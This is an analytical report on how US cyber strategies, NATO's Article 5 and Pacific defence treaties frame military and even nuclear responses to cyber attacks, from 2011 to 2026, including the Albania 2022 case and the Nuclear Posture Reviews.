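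In a less noticed answer, the department discussed the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to report to Congress after sending armed forces into hostilities. It said that a cyber operation might not involve sending anyone. A president who responded only through computer networks might therefore have no duty to report under that law, though this would be much harder to argue for a missile strike. Although the declaration treats all weapons alike, American domestic law may make a cyber response easier to order.

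The department would not describe its offensive capabilities. It had also said nothing about rules of engagement outside declared battle zones, according to the Benton Institute's *Pentagon*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Attacks and Pentagon Responses* reproduces an exchange in which Senator John McCain repeatedly asked Madelyn Creedon, a Pentagon official, what the consequence of an attack would be. Creedon said that it depended on the result and on knowing who was responsible, and that the response need not be a cyber attack. General Martin Dempsey, the country's most senior military officer, made the same point in June 2013, and Roulo's *Dempsey* quotes him as saying that the president would insist on having options.

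### The wording from 2015 to 2023

The Department of Defense (2015) introduced the category of "cyberattacks of significant consequence" in its next cyber strategy. These may involve loss of life, significant damage to property, serious harm to American foreign policy or serious economic harm. The president and the national security team would judge each case on its facts.

This category defines which attacks the armed forces must be ready to defend the country against. It does not set a threshold for war, and most of the text that follows it concerns cyber operations to blunt an attack. An operation that only damaged American foreign policy could fit the category but be far short of an armed attack in law.

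The promise of restraint also changed. In 2011 the White House said it would try other options before military force. In 2015 the Pentagon set a stricter rule for a milder kind of action, saying it would seek to exhaust network defence and law enforcement before conducting a cyber operation, and would conduct such operations under a "doctrine of restraint". The United States remained prepared to answer with conventional military power if necessary, as Seldin (2015) reported in *Pentagon's New Cyber Strategy Warns Adversaries US Will Hit Back*.

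In December 2015 the Pentagon sent Congress a separate report on deterrence, more than a year late. According to Nextgov's *White House sends cyber deterrence policy to Congress* (2015), it named four priorities: attacks meant to cause casualties, disrupt critical infrastructure or interfere with military command and control, and theft of intellectual property, which is espionage. The list was "neither exhaustive nor static", and the government could respond with any instrument of power, including force. Castelli (2015), in *Analyst criticizes Obama administration's cyber deterrence report*, noted that the report acknowledged the need for a declaratory policy but did not set one out. Jim Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it a "laundry list".

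The first Trump administration was blunter. The White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018) aimed to "deter and, if necessary, punish" those who use cyber tools maliciously. Oxford Analytica's *US aggression risks deepening cyber conflict* quotes the strategy's list of responses, which covers "all instruments of national power" and specifies "military (both kinetic and cyber)", where the 2011 strategy had said only "military". In a *Statement on the National Cyber Strategy* (Trump, 2018), President Trump promised to use "all available means". "Available" is broader than "necessary", and necessity is a condition of lawful self-defence, but one word in a press statement is weak evidence of a change in legal policy.

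The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 kept nearly the same list, again including kinetic military force. It presented these tools as part of a campaign to disrupt and dismantle hostile groups, rather than as a response to a particular attack. Much of the document was about domestic regulation, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) identifies as one of the clearest differences between the strategy and its successor.

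The option of military force has been explicit since May 2011, and later texts have mostly changed the tone and the conditions around it. Observers have nevertheless tended to describe each new text as the toughest so far. Healey called the 2011 paragraph the strongest American statement yet, Fox Business counted the November report among the clearest, and Thompson (2018), in *New Wine in Old Bottles*, called the 2018 strategy the strongest declaratory policy.

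### The strategy of March 2026

The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March 2026. It is seven pages long, compared with 40 for the 2018 strategy and 39 for the 2023 one, according to Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026). The strategy's key sentence is "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm," which is nearly the same thing Miller had said in 2010.

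TechRadar's *'American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace'* correctly took this to mean that cyber attacks could bring real-world responses, but those also include sanctions and arrests. The administration goes on to list dismantling networks, pursuing hackers and spies, and sanctioning foreign hacking companies as consequences. It also promises to use "all instruments of national power" to make the consequences of aggression more severe. That phrase normally includes the armed forces, as it did explicitly in 2018, but the 2026 text is still less explicit about a military response than the 2011 one.

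| | 2011 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Hostile acts in cyberspace", when a response is "warranted" | "Cyber threats to America", including adversaries who "seek to harm us" and those who already have |
| Means | "All necessary means", with military force on the list | "All instruments of national power", inside or outside cyberspace, with no list |
| Legal limits | "Applicable international law", and the UN Charter on self-defence | No reference to international law, the Charter or self-defence |
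| Restraint | Other options before military force "whenever we can" | No promise to use force last; the government will act "swiftly, deliberately, and proactively" |
| Allies | Hostile acts "could compel actions" under defence treaties | Cooperation with allies, who must bear a fair share of "cost and responsibility"; no reference to treaties |

Omitting the conditions does not change the law, because the Charter binds the United States regardless of what a strategy says, and nothing in the 2026 text withdraws the legal position that Koh set out. The strategy's brevity may explain some of the omissions but not all of them, since it still covers cryptocurrencies and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that this administration does not want to publicize limits on itself.

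The government also wants to act earlier than it did in 2011, when it wrote mainly of responding to hostile acts. In its 2026 strategy, it aims to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks". Shutting down an intruder's servers may not require the government to claim self-defence, but a missile strike would require it to show that an armed attack was imminent, and the strategy contains no test for imminence.

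The administration criticised its predecessors for "partial measures and ambiguous strategies" but set no level of damage at which it would use force. It named three operations as proof of its resolve: seizing $15 billion from online scammers, supporting the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and blinding Venezuelan defences during the capture of Maduro. Cyber forces supported physical operations in the last two cases, but none of the three was a military response to a cyber attack, so they are weak evidence about when the United States would make one.

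Executive Order 14390, which President Trump signed with the strategy, does little to clarify this. It concerns cybercrime and fraud against American citizens (EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* gives its full title). It directs law enforcement agencies to act against international scam gangs and asks the attorney general to recommend a way of compensating victims. Mondaq's *New National Cyber Strategy and EO Lays Out a Path* predicted that further orders would fill in the strategy's details.

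The national cyber director had also promised an action plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found on 11 March that the plan did not appear to have been released with the strategy, and that it was unclear whether the administration would ask Congress for new powers to conduct offensive operations. It also raised questions about the administration's offer of incentives to private companies to disrupt hostile networks, including who would approve their targets and what risks the country would run. A foreign state that traced such an operation to an American company might well treat it as the work of the American government. In June 2026 the March announcement was still the newest item in the news list on the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director* website.

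## How NATO and other alliances decide whether a cyber attack triggers mutual defence

During the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, its defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, acknowledged that NATO did not define such attacks as clear military action, so the alliance's promise of help did not automatically apply. That promise is in Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. Members agreed to treat "an armed attack against one or more of them in Europe or North America" as an attack on all, and to each help the victim with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The treaty does not mention computers, and amending it would be slow because every member would have to ratify the change. In 2014 the members instead agreed on how to interpret it.

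### The Wales paragraph of 2014

NATO's leaders set out their agreed position in paragraph 72 of the *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014). They repeated a warning from their 2010 strategy that cyber attacks could become serious enough to endanger the prosperity and security of individual members and the whole region, and added that the impact "could be as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack". They therefore affirmed that cyber defence is part of collective defence, one of NATO's core tasks. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member has a seat, would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when to invoke Article 5 in response to a cyber attack.

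The argument bases the obligation to defend on the harm done, much like the legal test of scale and effects. Prucková, in *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, points out that the leaders wrote "when" and not "if", so they assumed that some cyber attack could qualify. But the paragraph does not use the term "armed attack". Article 5 requires an armed attack, so the Council would still have to find that one had taken place, and its members disagree about the relevant law.

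The leaders promised much less for ordinary attacks. According to the same paragraph, NATO's "fundamental" responsibility in cyber defence is to protect its own networks. Members must protect theirs, and may expect help "in accordance with the spirit of solidarity". Christopher Painter, the US State Department's cyber coordinator, was most pleased that the allies also agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. Breaking Defense reported that he told a panel there had been "some doubt before".

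### Why NATO set no threshold

At the same panel, Sorin Ducaru, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, said the allies had made "a conscious decision" that "there is benefit in keeping flexibility and ambiguity". He argued that Article 5 had never had a fixed trigger for any kind of weapon because its drafters meant governments to invoke it politically, in a specific context. Governments had done so only after the attacks of September 2001, which the founders had never contemplated, so a list of triggers drawn up in 1949 would almost certainly have left out hijacked airliners.

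Breaking Defense drew a comparison with the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was deterred even though many people doubted that the United States would risk nuclear attack on its own cities to defend West Germany. The comparison is imperfect because it can be hard to identify who is behind a cyber attack, whereas the source of a Soviet tank invasion would have been obvious.

Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general from 2014 to 2024, gave a more tactical reason for vagueness. Prucková quotes him as saying that the level of attack that would trigger Article 5, and the response to it, "must remain purposefully vague" so that an attacker cannot work out how much it can safely do. She notes that NATO has still given one hint, by acknowledging that attacks like those on Estonia in 2007 could trigger Article 5 today.

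A simpler explanation may be that the allies could not have agreed on a threshold if they had tried. In *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* (The National Interest, 2014), published on the eve of the Wales summit, Klara Tothova Jordan of the Atlantic Council expected the Americans to accept a lower threshold than the Europeans. She also suspected that a government's view would depend on whether it was the victim or was being called on to help. Jordan wanted the allies to agree that large-scale economic disruption could be enough, and to rehearse scenarios together, but she admitted that getting all 28 members at the time to do so would be hugely difficult.

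NATO official James Appathurai, who was overseeing a new strategy on covert attacks, told Sky News around the start of 2025 that the alliance must be clearer about what would trigger a joint response. The Kyiv Independent reported that he saw "a real prospect" that an attack would cause many casualties or very substantial economic damage.

### From attack to response

NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, in 2001, so the best guides to the procedure are the treaty, officials' later statements, and the events of that year.

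The victim normally begins by identifying its attacker. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the Canadian diplomat David Angell told members of Canada's parliament that "joint attribution would not be required", because many allies prefer to name attackers nationally. He added that invoking Article 5 would still take consensus. In NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the Council likewise cited national attributions. It recognised that Estonia, France, Britain and the United States had each blamed Russian military intelligence for cyber operations, and recalled that Germany and the Czech Republic had attributed others in 2024.

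On 12 September 2001, the North Atlantic Council said that Article 5 would cover the previous day's attacks if they had come from abroad. It confirmed this on 2 October, after American officials presented their evidence. A member that suffers a cyber attack would probably also have to present evidence to its allies. They need not publish a joint finding, but each has to be convinced enough not to object. Convincing them is harder if the best evidence comes from a source the victim does not want to reveal to 31 other governments.

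The victim can also ask for consultations. Under Article 4, the allies must consult whenever any one of them believes that a member's "territorial integrity, political independence or security" is threatened, even if no one has found that an armed attack has happened. Poland requested consultations in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace, and Estonia did so later that month after Russian fighter aircraft entered its airspace. Allies customarily consult under Article 4 before invoking Article 5, but they don't have to, and in 2001 the Council turned to Article 5 within a day of the 11 September attacks.

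The Council then has to decide whether the event was an armed attack. A decision passes without a vote if nobody objects, so any of the 32 members can block it. If one did, the victim could still defend itself under the UN Charter, and willing allies could join in at its request. But they would be acting as a coalition rather than as NATO, and the attacker would learn that the alliance was divided.

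Even a unanimous decision does not commit any member to use force. Each ally chooses the action "it deems necessary" and carries it out under its own constitution, which in some countries means asking parliament first. In The National Interest, Jordan suggested that an ally might only reroute internet traffic through its own network, watch for further attacks, help manage the crisis or issue a diplomatic statement. Another might send aircraft, because Article 5 does not limit the response to computer networks.

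In October 2001, the allies agreed to fairly modest measures. They would share more intelligence, open their airspace and ports to American forces, and send NATO surveillance aircraft to patrol the United States. The Americans began the war in Afghanistan with their own coalition. Since this was NATO's response as an institution to an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, it would be unlikely to do more after a cyber attack that killed nobody.

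Prucková notes that the allies may also coordinate economic or diplomatic measures against an attacker without invoking Article 5. So far they have always responded to cyber attacks this way.

### The wording after Wales

At the 2016 Warsaw summit, NATO leaders recognised cyberspace as "a domain of operations", alongside air, land and sea. This change mainly affected military planners, who now had to prepare for cyberspace as they did for the other three. The leaders also said that the Council could invoke Article 5 in response to hybrid warfare, which mixes open and covert, military and civilian methods. If an attacker combined a cyber attack on a railway with arson at its depots, the allies could judge the whole campaign without having to decide whether the cyber attack alone was grave enough.

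In Brussels in 2018, NATO allies began to fill the gap in planning left by the Wales promise. They agreed that an ally may volunteer its own cyber operations for a NATO mission and keep control of them.

The most significant change came in June 2021, also in Brussels, when the leaders accepted that cyber operations "might, in certain circumstances" add up to an armed attack, the legal term missing from the Wales paragraph. They also said that their response "need not be restricted to the cyber domain".

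In the strategy they adopted at Madrid in 2022, the NATO allies wrote that "a single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach the level of an armed attack. Their statement a year earlier had used the more cautious "might, in certain circumstances". They repeated the Madrid wording almost exactly at Vilnius in 2023. None of these texts gives a number of operations, a period over which to count them or a level of damage, so a government arguing that several operations together amounted to an armed attack would have no agreed criteria to use.

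At The Hague in June 2025, NATO leaders issued a five-paragraph declaration, mostly about spending, that reaffirmed Article 5 in general terms but did not repeat the language on cyber attacks. Their promise to spend 5% of national income on defence by 2035 did cover cyber defence, since up to 1.5 points can go on purposes that include protecting networks and infrastructure. The omission did not withdraw the policy on cyber attacks, which was still in force after the Ankara summit of July 2026. In November 2026, a senior NATO official told journalists in Brussels that cyber attacks could lead the allies to invoke Article 5 and that this policy was public.

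### Albania in 2022

Albania is the NATO member known to have come closest to asking for Article 5 to be invoked over a cyber attack. It had recently moved most public services online. On 15 July 2022 an attack destroyed data and locked files on government systems. The authorities shut down the main government websites and the public services portal while they dealt with it, so people could not get documents or make official appointments as usual. A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility and published stolen material.

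Iran probably attacked because Albania hosts some 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group that Tehran regards as a terrorist organisation. The group had planned a conference there for later that month. Microsoft and the FBI helped the Albanians investigate. American agencies later reported that Iranian state hackers had been inside the Albanian government's network for about 14 months before the attack.

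On 7 September the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Albania was breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Albania was apparently the first country to do this over a cyber attack. Rama called the step extreme but proportionate to an attack that had threatened to paralyse public services and erase state records. He also said the damage was small compared with what the attackers had intended, and the systems were working again. Iran denied involvement.

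Albania's allies responded quickly but without force. The United States blamed Iran on the same day. On 8 September the North Atlantic Council expressed solidarity and acknowledged the statements by Albania and other allies blaming Iran, but made no finding of its own. On 9 September the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. US Cyber Command also sent a team to help search Albanian networks for intruders.

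Rama told Politico that October that his government had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. The legal case would have been weak. The attack killed nobody, and the government recovered its systems within weeks, so it would fall short of an armed attack under most published national positions. A request would also have forced 29 other governments to say whether they considered it an Iranian attack on them all. If even one had refused, the 2014 promise would have looked less credible.

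Albania's experience is hard to reconcile with the hint about Estonia. The 2022 attack destroyed data as well as interrupting services, so it was arguably worse than the one on Estonia, yet NATO still did not invoke Article 5. Breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran did not protect Albania either. Within days of the expulsions, a second attack disrupted the police system used at Albania's borders, and officials again blamed Iran.

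### The dispute of 2026 over Russian attacks

Albania had suffered two attacks from a distant state, but members nearer Russia face a continuous campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Hybrid Warfare Activities in Europe* (2026) cites one investigation that counted at least 151 incidents between February 2022 and March 2026, and a separate study that found a fourfold rise from 2023 to 2024. Most incidents involved sabotage, arson or other physical acts, but some were serious cyber attacks. One opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam in April 2025, and another hit 30 energy facilities in Poland that December. Russia routinely denies responsibility, and the strength of the evidence varies by case.

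The Norwegian attack resembles the American government's standard example of a cyber attack that counts as a use of force, which is opening a dam. But no populated area lay in the water's path, and nobody was hurt. Norway did not ask its allies to invoke Article 5.

On 13 July 2026 several European governments jointly accused Russia of cyber attacks. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the FSB, Russia's security service, had coordinated a cyber campaign against at least ten European countries. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep* reports that some of it was espionage and some was meant to sabotage operations such as the Polish railways. France, Germany and Finland summoned the Russian ambassadors. The EU imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations, which its diplomatic service, the EEAS, said included military intelligence officers, criminals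 and private companies. Romania announced that it had also been a target, according to Popescu's *Romania condemns Russian-linked cyberattacks targeting EU and NATO allies* (2026).

The North Atlantic Council joined in the same day, calling Russia's activities "a threat to Allied security" in NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026). The full text, published in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, does not mention Article 5. It is also slightly softer than NATO's statement of July 2025, in which the allies said that they "will respond" to cyber threats when and how they choose. In 2026 they wrote only that they were "prepared to respond". The change may only reflect a different drafter, but after a year of further attacks it is hard to read as a tougher line.

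Euronews reported on 11 September 2026 that experts and diplomats believed Europe's failure to respond properly to Russian hybrid attacks was weakening NATO's deterrence and making the Kremlin more willing to take risks (*NATO's deterrence increasingly undermined by lack of response to Russian 'hybrid' attacks*, 2026). The previous month, someone had left a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport, a hub for supplies to Ukraine. A few days after the Euronews article, the Ukrainian agency UNN reported that the allies were considering how to respond to sabotage and cyber attacks but had no consensus on using Article 5 (*У НАТО заговорили про статтю 5 через російські гібридні атаки*, 2026).

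The rising number of incidents fits the critics' argument but does not prove it. Russia might have stepped up its campaign anyway as the war in Ukraine went on, and governments have become more willing to report suspicious fires and outages. NATO may also have deterred the attacks that worry it most, since Russia has so far avoided operations that kill large numbers of people on allied territory. The critics' case is strongest where one kind of attack keeps recurring despite repeated protests of the same kind.

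Mark Rutte, the secretary general, kept to the policy of vagueness. At a public event in the United States in September, he declined to say whether Article 5 would apply to an attack whose nature was not obvious when an audience member asked (BlackSeaNews' *Рютте відмовився відповісти, чи буде активовано статтю 5*). The Brussels Times' *NATO says it is ready to counter Russian hybrid attacks* (2026) reports him as saying that NATO had a range of responses ready, and that countries wanting to send Russia a signal after each incident should give Ukraine more support. Allies can give that support without each other's permission, and it penalises Russia without anyone having to call a cyber attack an armed attack.

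Others have looked for a response stronger than a protest but short of invoking Article 5. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, the chairman of NATO's military committee, said in late 2025 that the alliance was considering whether to be "proactive instead of reactive". According to Lachter (2025), in *NATO considers ‘more aggressive’ response to Russia’s hybrid threats*, this might include pre-emptive cyber operations, which Dragone thought could still count as defensive. Many allies would want to see the legal argument for that view.

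EU defence ministers discussed a more cautious idea in September 2026, an emergency consultation procedure modelled on NATO's Article 4 (The Insider's *EU weighs NATO Article 4-style mechanism to coordinate response to hybrid attacks* (2026)). The EU already has a mutual-defence clause that requires members to help a victim of armed aggression "by all the means in their power". This wording is stronger than NATO's, but as in NATO, governments must agree that an attack was grave enough. A consultation procedure would at least let them meet before they had agreed on that.

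The most direct statement of the year came at a briefing in Brussels on 30 November (date from 24 Канал's *Можуть задіяти статтю 5*, 2026). Speaking anonymously, the senior official who called the policy public said that hybrid attacks, including cyber attacks, could reach the level at which allies would invoke Article 5, and that their response would depend on the situation at the time. The fuller account in BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО* shows that this was far from a threat of war, because the official said NATO did not have to reply in kind and might answer a large cyber attack with sanctions, expulsions or a change in where it stationed its forces.

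The same official argued that firm responses calm the situation because they show Moscow that its threats will not work, and saw "zero" evidence that the attacks had reduced support for Ukraine. The critics would agree that firm responses calm the situation, but they complain that the responses have not been firm. The briefing restated the position that the allies had held since 2014 for cyber attacks and since 2016 for hybrid ones, although newspapers presented it as a warning to Russia.

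### American commitments to Australia, Japan and the Philippines

The United States has extended three of its Pacific defence treaties to cover cyber attacks in some way, but the commitments differ in strength.

The earliest was with Australia, in September 2011, three years before NATO's Wales summit. The two governments said that if a cyber attack threatened the "territorial integrity, political independence or security" of either, they "would consult together and determine appropriate options to address the threat". The wording follows Article III of the 1951 ANZUS treaty, which covers consultation, rather than Article IV, which covers armed attack. The NATO equivalent is Article 4. A threat to either country's security is enough to trigger the commitment, but it only requires them to consult.

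The US-Japan statement of April 2019 is the closest to NATO's position. The two countries' foreign and defence ministers affirmed that a cyber attack "could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack" under Article V of their 1960 security treaty. The two governments would decide case by case, in close consultation. NATO's leaders first linked cyber attacks to the term "armed attack" two years later, in Brussels. Two governments should also be able to agree more easily than NATO's 32, although Japan's constitution restricts what its own forces may do.

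Article V of the US-Japan security treaty covers only attacks "in the territories under the administration of Japan", which include the American bases there, so the obligation falls mostly on the United States. The United States might have to act if a cyber attack blacked out Tokyo, but Japan would have no matching duty under that clause if one blacked out Los Angeles. NATO's European members would at least have to consider whether the Los Angeles attack triggered mutual defence.

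The Philippine commitment is the vaguest about cyber attacks. In guidelines published in May 2023, the US and Philippine defence departments recognised that threats could arise in cyberspace as well as on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and agreed to work together on cyber defence, but they did not say that a cyber attack could be an armed attack. They did specify that an armed attack on either country's public vessels, aircraft or armed forces, including their coast guards, anywhere in the South China Sea would invoke the 1951 mutual defence treaty.

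All three treaties commit the parties to "act to meet the common danger" in line with their constitutions, but unlike NATO's Article 5, none of them mentions armed force at that point. In practice, though, Japan could respond to a crippling cyber attack by citing a sentence that the United States had already accepted, while the Philippines would first have to persuade the United States that their 1951 treaty covered the attack.

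## United States nuclear policy and non-nuclear attacks, from 2010 to the 2026 review

In 2011 the White House reserved the right to use "all necessary means" against hostile acts in cyberspace, but it did not say whether those means included nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Reviews explain when the country might use them. The 2010, 2018 and 2022 reviews allowed for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, but the paragraph that states this policy in each review does not mention cyber attacks. Whether a cyber attack could qualify depends on a few general phrases, which the Pentagon has changed twice.

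### The position in 2010

In its April 2010 review, the Obama administration said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It did not define these circumstances. It described deterring nuclear attack as the fundamental role of nuclear weapons, but kept a narrow range of cases in which they might also deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack by states that had nuclear weapons or were breaking their promises not to acquire them.

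That list did not include cyber attacks, so a literal reader could conclude that the administration did not intend to answer them with nuclear weapons. Greg Weaver, a Joint Staff official who helped write the next review, disagreed. Defense News quotes him as saying the Obama policy "didn't rule out anything as a potential extreme circumstance". The wording allows either reading, but the administration's long-term aim was clearer. CyberScoop's *Experts push back on Trump administration's call to respond to cyberattacks* quotes its aim to "continue to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear attacks", and eventually to make deterring nuclear attack their only purpose.

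By contrast, a January 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, treated cyber attack as something that nuclear weapons should help deter. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* considered an "existential" cyber attack, meaning one that did so much damage to military forces, power, communications, fuel and finance that the government might lose control of the country. The board doubted that the Pentagon could protect all its systems against the most capable states. It advised the department to make sure that nuclear forces, and the systems that direct them, would survive such an attack, so that the threat of a nuclear response could help deter it. The Obama administration did not adopt this advice as declaratory policy.

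### The 2018 wording

The first Trump administration stated its policy on page 21 of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018). It kept the Obama administration's sentence about extreme circumstances almost word for word and added two sentences about what those circumstances could include.

The phrase "extreme circumstances" is less of a limit than it seems, because the Pentagon wrote that such circumstances "could include" significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. A president may therefore decide that such an attack was not extreme enough, or that a different kind of event qualifies.

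The paragraph does not define "vital interests" either. Strategists generally use the term for interests that a country would fight a major war over, but the president decides which interests qualify, and they may be those of an ally or partner. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful in one case, an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's very survival was at stake. The term "vital interests" is broader than that, because a state can lose a vital interest and survive. The Pentagon did promise in the 2018 review that any nuclear operations would follow the law of armed conflict, and the UN Charter's limits on self-defence apply to a nuclear response as they do to any other.

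"Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" was a new category. "Non-nuclear" rules out one kind of weapon and admits all the rest. "Strategic" usually describes an attack on a country's ability to function or to wage war at all, as opposed to an attack on troops in a battle. "Significant" implies a minimum size but gives no figure. The Pentagon listed two groups of targets and said that the category was not limited to them:

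- the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, an ally or a partner
- American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities"

The civilian group is very wide. It covers infrastructure of any kind, and "partner" normally includes countries that have no defence treaty with the United States. Read literally, it includes the 2015 blackout in Ukraine as an attack on a partner's infrastructure. Treating a few hours without electricity as grounds for considering nuclear use would be absurd, so the words "significant" and "extreme" are almost the only limits on the category.

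Cyber attacks on nuclear command and control are dangerous for a different reason, which is that they could look like the start of a nuclear first strike. Command and control consists of the warning, communication and decision systems through which a president learns of an attack and orders a response. An attack that blinded early-warning satellites or cut the president off from missile crews might kill nobody. But an enemy planning a first strike would have good reason to begin that way, and officials might have only minutes to decide whether missiles were coming. The attacker could also have a more limited aim. Early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so an enemy in a regional war might want to disable them for that reason alone. An intruder in these systems might also only be spying.

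The two new sentences classify attacks by target, so they neither mention cyber attack nor exclude it. Elsewhere in the review, the Pentagon was more explicit about cyber capabilities. It wrote that China's space and cyber capabilities "could decisively affect the outcome of a conflict", and it described Iran's offensive cyber capabilities just before explaining how it would deter an Iranian non-nuclear strategic attack.

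On page 22 the Pentagon rejected a "no first use" policy, a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless someone else had used them first. It said it would "retain some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear response. It used slightly milder language about non-nuclear attacks than about nuclear ones. Adversaries had to understand that the United States "will defeat non-nuclear strategic attacks", whereas nuclear escalation would bring "unacceptable consequences for them". Defeating an attack might mean only stopping it. The difference is not sharp, because in the next paragraph the Pentagon threatened a "credible risk of intolerable consequences" for both kinds of aggression.

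### The leaked draft and the officials' explanations

A draft of the review leaked in mid-January 2018. Defense One's *No, the US Won't Respond to A Cyber Attack with Nukes* recounts that military leaders had been pushing back since 16 January, when The New York Times reported that the Pentagon was suggesting nuclear arms as a counter to devastating cyber attacks. Defense News quoted a passage of the draft in which the Pentagon said that the president would have a growing range of options for deterring strategic attacks by Russia, which might now target American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "in space and cyber space". The draft thus mentioned cyberspace as somewhere Russia might attack nuclear command systems, but did not propose a nuclear response to cyber attacks in general.

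The review the Pentagon published on 2 February no longer contained the words "in space and cyber space". Defense News reported that the Pentagon had replaced the whole line, but a version of it remains on page 31, which says Russian strategic attacks "could now include attacks against U.S. NC3". The nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis argued in *"WannaCry" About Trump's Nuclear Posture Review?* that the deletion obscured the meaning without changing it. He was right about this passage, because attacks on nuclear command systems include cyber attacks.

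According to Defense News, "cyber" also remained in a later passage on hedging against future dangers, which lists it among strategic threats, along with chemical and biological ones. Lewis treats cyber attacks as one of the review's examples of a significant non-nuclear strategic attack. That is a reasonable inference from the passage, but the Pentagon did not include "cyber" in its definition of such an attack.

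Officials explained the policy in noticeably different ways in the days around publication:

- General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed on 30 January that "We never said 'cyber'". He also said that the country reserved the right to respond if an attack killed many people or interrupted nuclear command and control.
- Robert Soofer, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear policy, said on 1 February that "we don't talk about cyber". When reporters asked whether a debilitating cyber attack could lead to a nuclear response, he said yes, if the context was right, and gave the example of an attack causing thousands of casualties in a city.
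- Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, said on 2 February that after a strategic attack with "substantial impacts to our infrastructure or people", the response "might involve nuclear weapons". He added that there was "no automaticity".
- John Rood, the undersecretary for policy, did not directly answer a question that day about a disruption of services. He said officials would want to know whether the attacker had also used biological, chemical or conventional weapons.

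None of the four ruled out a nuclear response to a cyber attack, and all made it depend on the harm and the context. They differed on how much harm it would take. Soofer's example involved mass casualties, Shanahan's description could cover damage to infrastructure alone, and Rood's questions suggested a wider war. Foreign governments would therefore have heard three different thresholds from the Pentagon in two days.

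The officials did agree that the policy was the same as in 2010. Selva told reporters that the idea had been in the earlier review but "we just didn't say what we meant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2018). He had a point, because the Obama administration had not ruled out a nuclear response to any particular attack. But it had deliberately played down the role of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear attacks. The Trump administration chose to publicize that role, which changed declaratory policy even if the plans behind it stayed the same.

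### What the Biden administration changed in 2022

In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration dropped the 2018 category and its list of targets. It brought back the statement that the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, along with the "narrow range" of other cases. In 2010 that range had covered conventional, chemical and biological attacks, but in 2022 it covered attacks "that have strategic effect", by any means. A sufficiently destructive cyber attack fits that description, so on this point the 2022 wording is closer to the Trump administration's 2018 text than to the Obama administration's 2010 text.

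| | 2010 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of nuclear weapons | Fundamental role is to deter nuclear attack | Deterring nuclear attack is the highest priority but "not the sole purpose" | "Fundamental role" is to deter nuclear attack |
| When the US would consider using them | "Extreme circumstances" | "Extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" | "Extreme circumstances" |
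| Non-nuclear attacks in view | A narrow range: conventional, chemical or biological | Attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, command or warning, among others | A "narrow range" of attacks with "strategic effect" |
| Cyber attack named in the policy paragraph | No | No | No |

Before taking office, Joe Biden said that the sole purpose of the American nuclear arsenal should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate for one. In 2022 his administration considered declaring this as policy, along with a promise of no first use. It rejected both because, it said, competitors were developing non-nuclear capabilities that "could inflict strategic-level damage", and some allies and partners were particularly vulnerable to them. It kept the sole-purpose declaration as a goal.

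The Pentagon was more specific about countries than about types of attack. It said it would rely on superior non-nuclear forces to deter regional aggression by Iran, as long as Iran had no nuclear weapons. It said North Korea could carry out "rapid strategic attacks in East Asia" without using nuclear weapons, and that American nuclear weapons helped to deter such attacks. The phrase probably refers mainly to missiles, artillery and chemical weapons. For Russia and China, the Pentagon saw some opportunity to rely less on nuclear weapons where a nuclear threat "may not be credible" and other options existed. It gave one example of an extreme circumstance, a near-simultaneous conflict with two nuclear-armed states.

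### The promise to states without nuclear weapons

All three reviews include a negative security assurance, a promise that the United States will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none, belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and keeps its obligations under the treaty. The promise covers most of the world's countries and makes no exception for cyber attacks. If a cyber attack by one of these countries caused a catastrophic blackout in the United States, the declared policy would allow a conventional military response but not a nuclear one.

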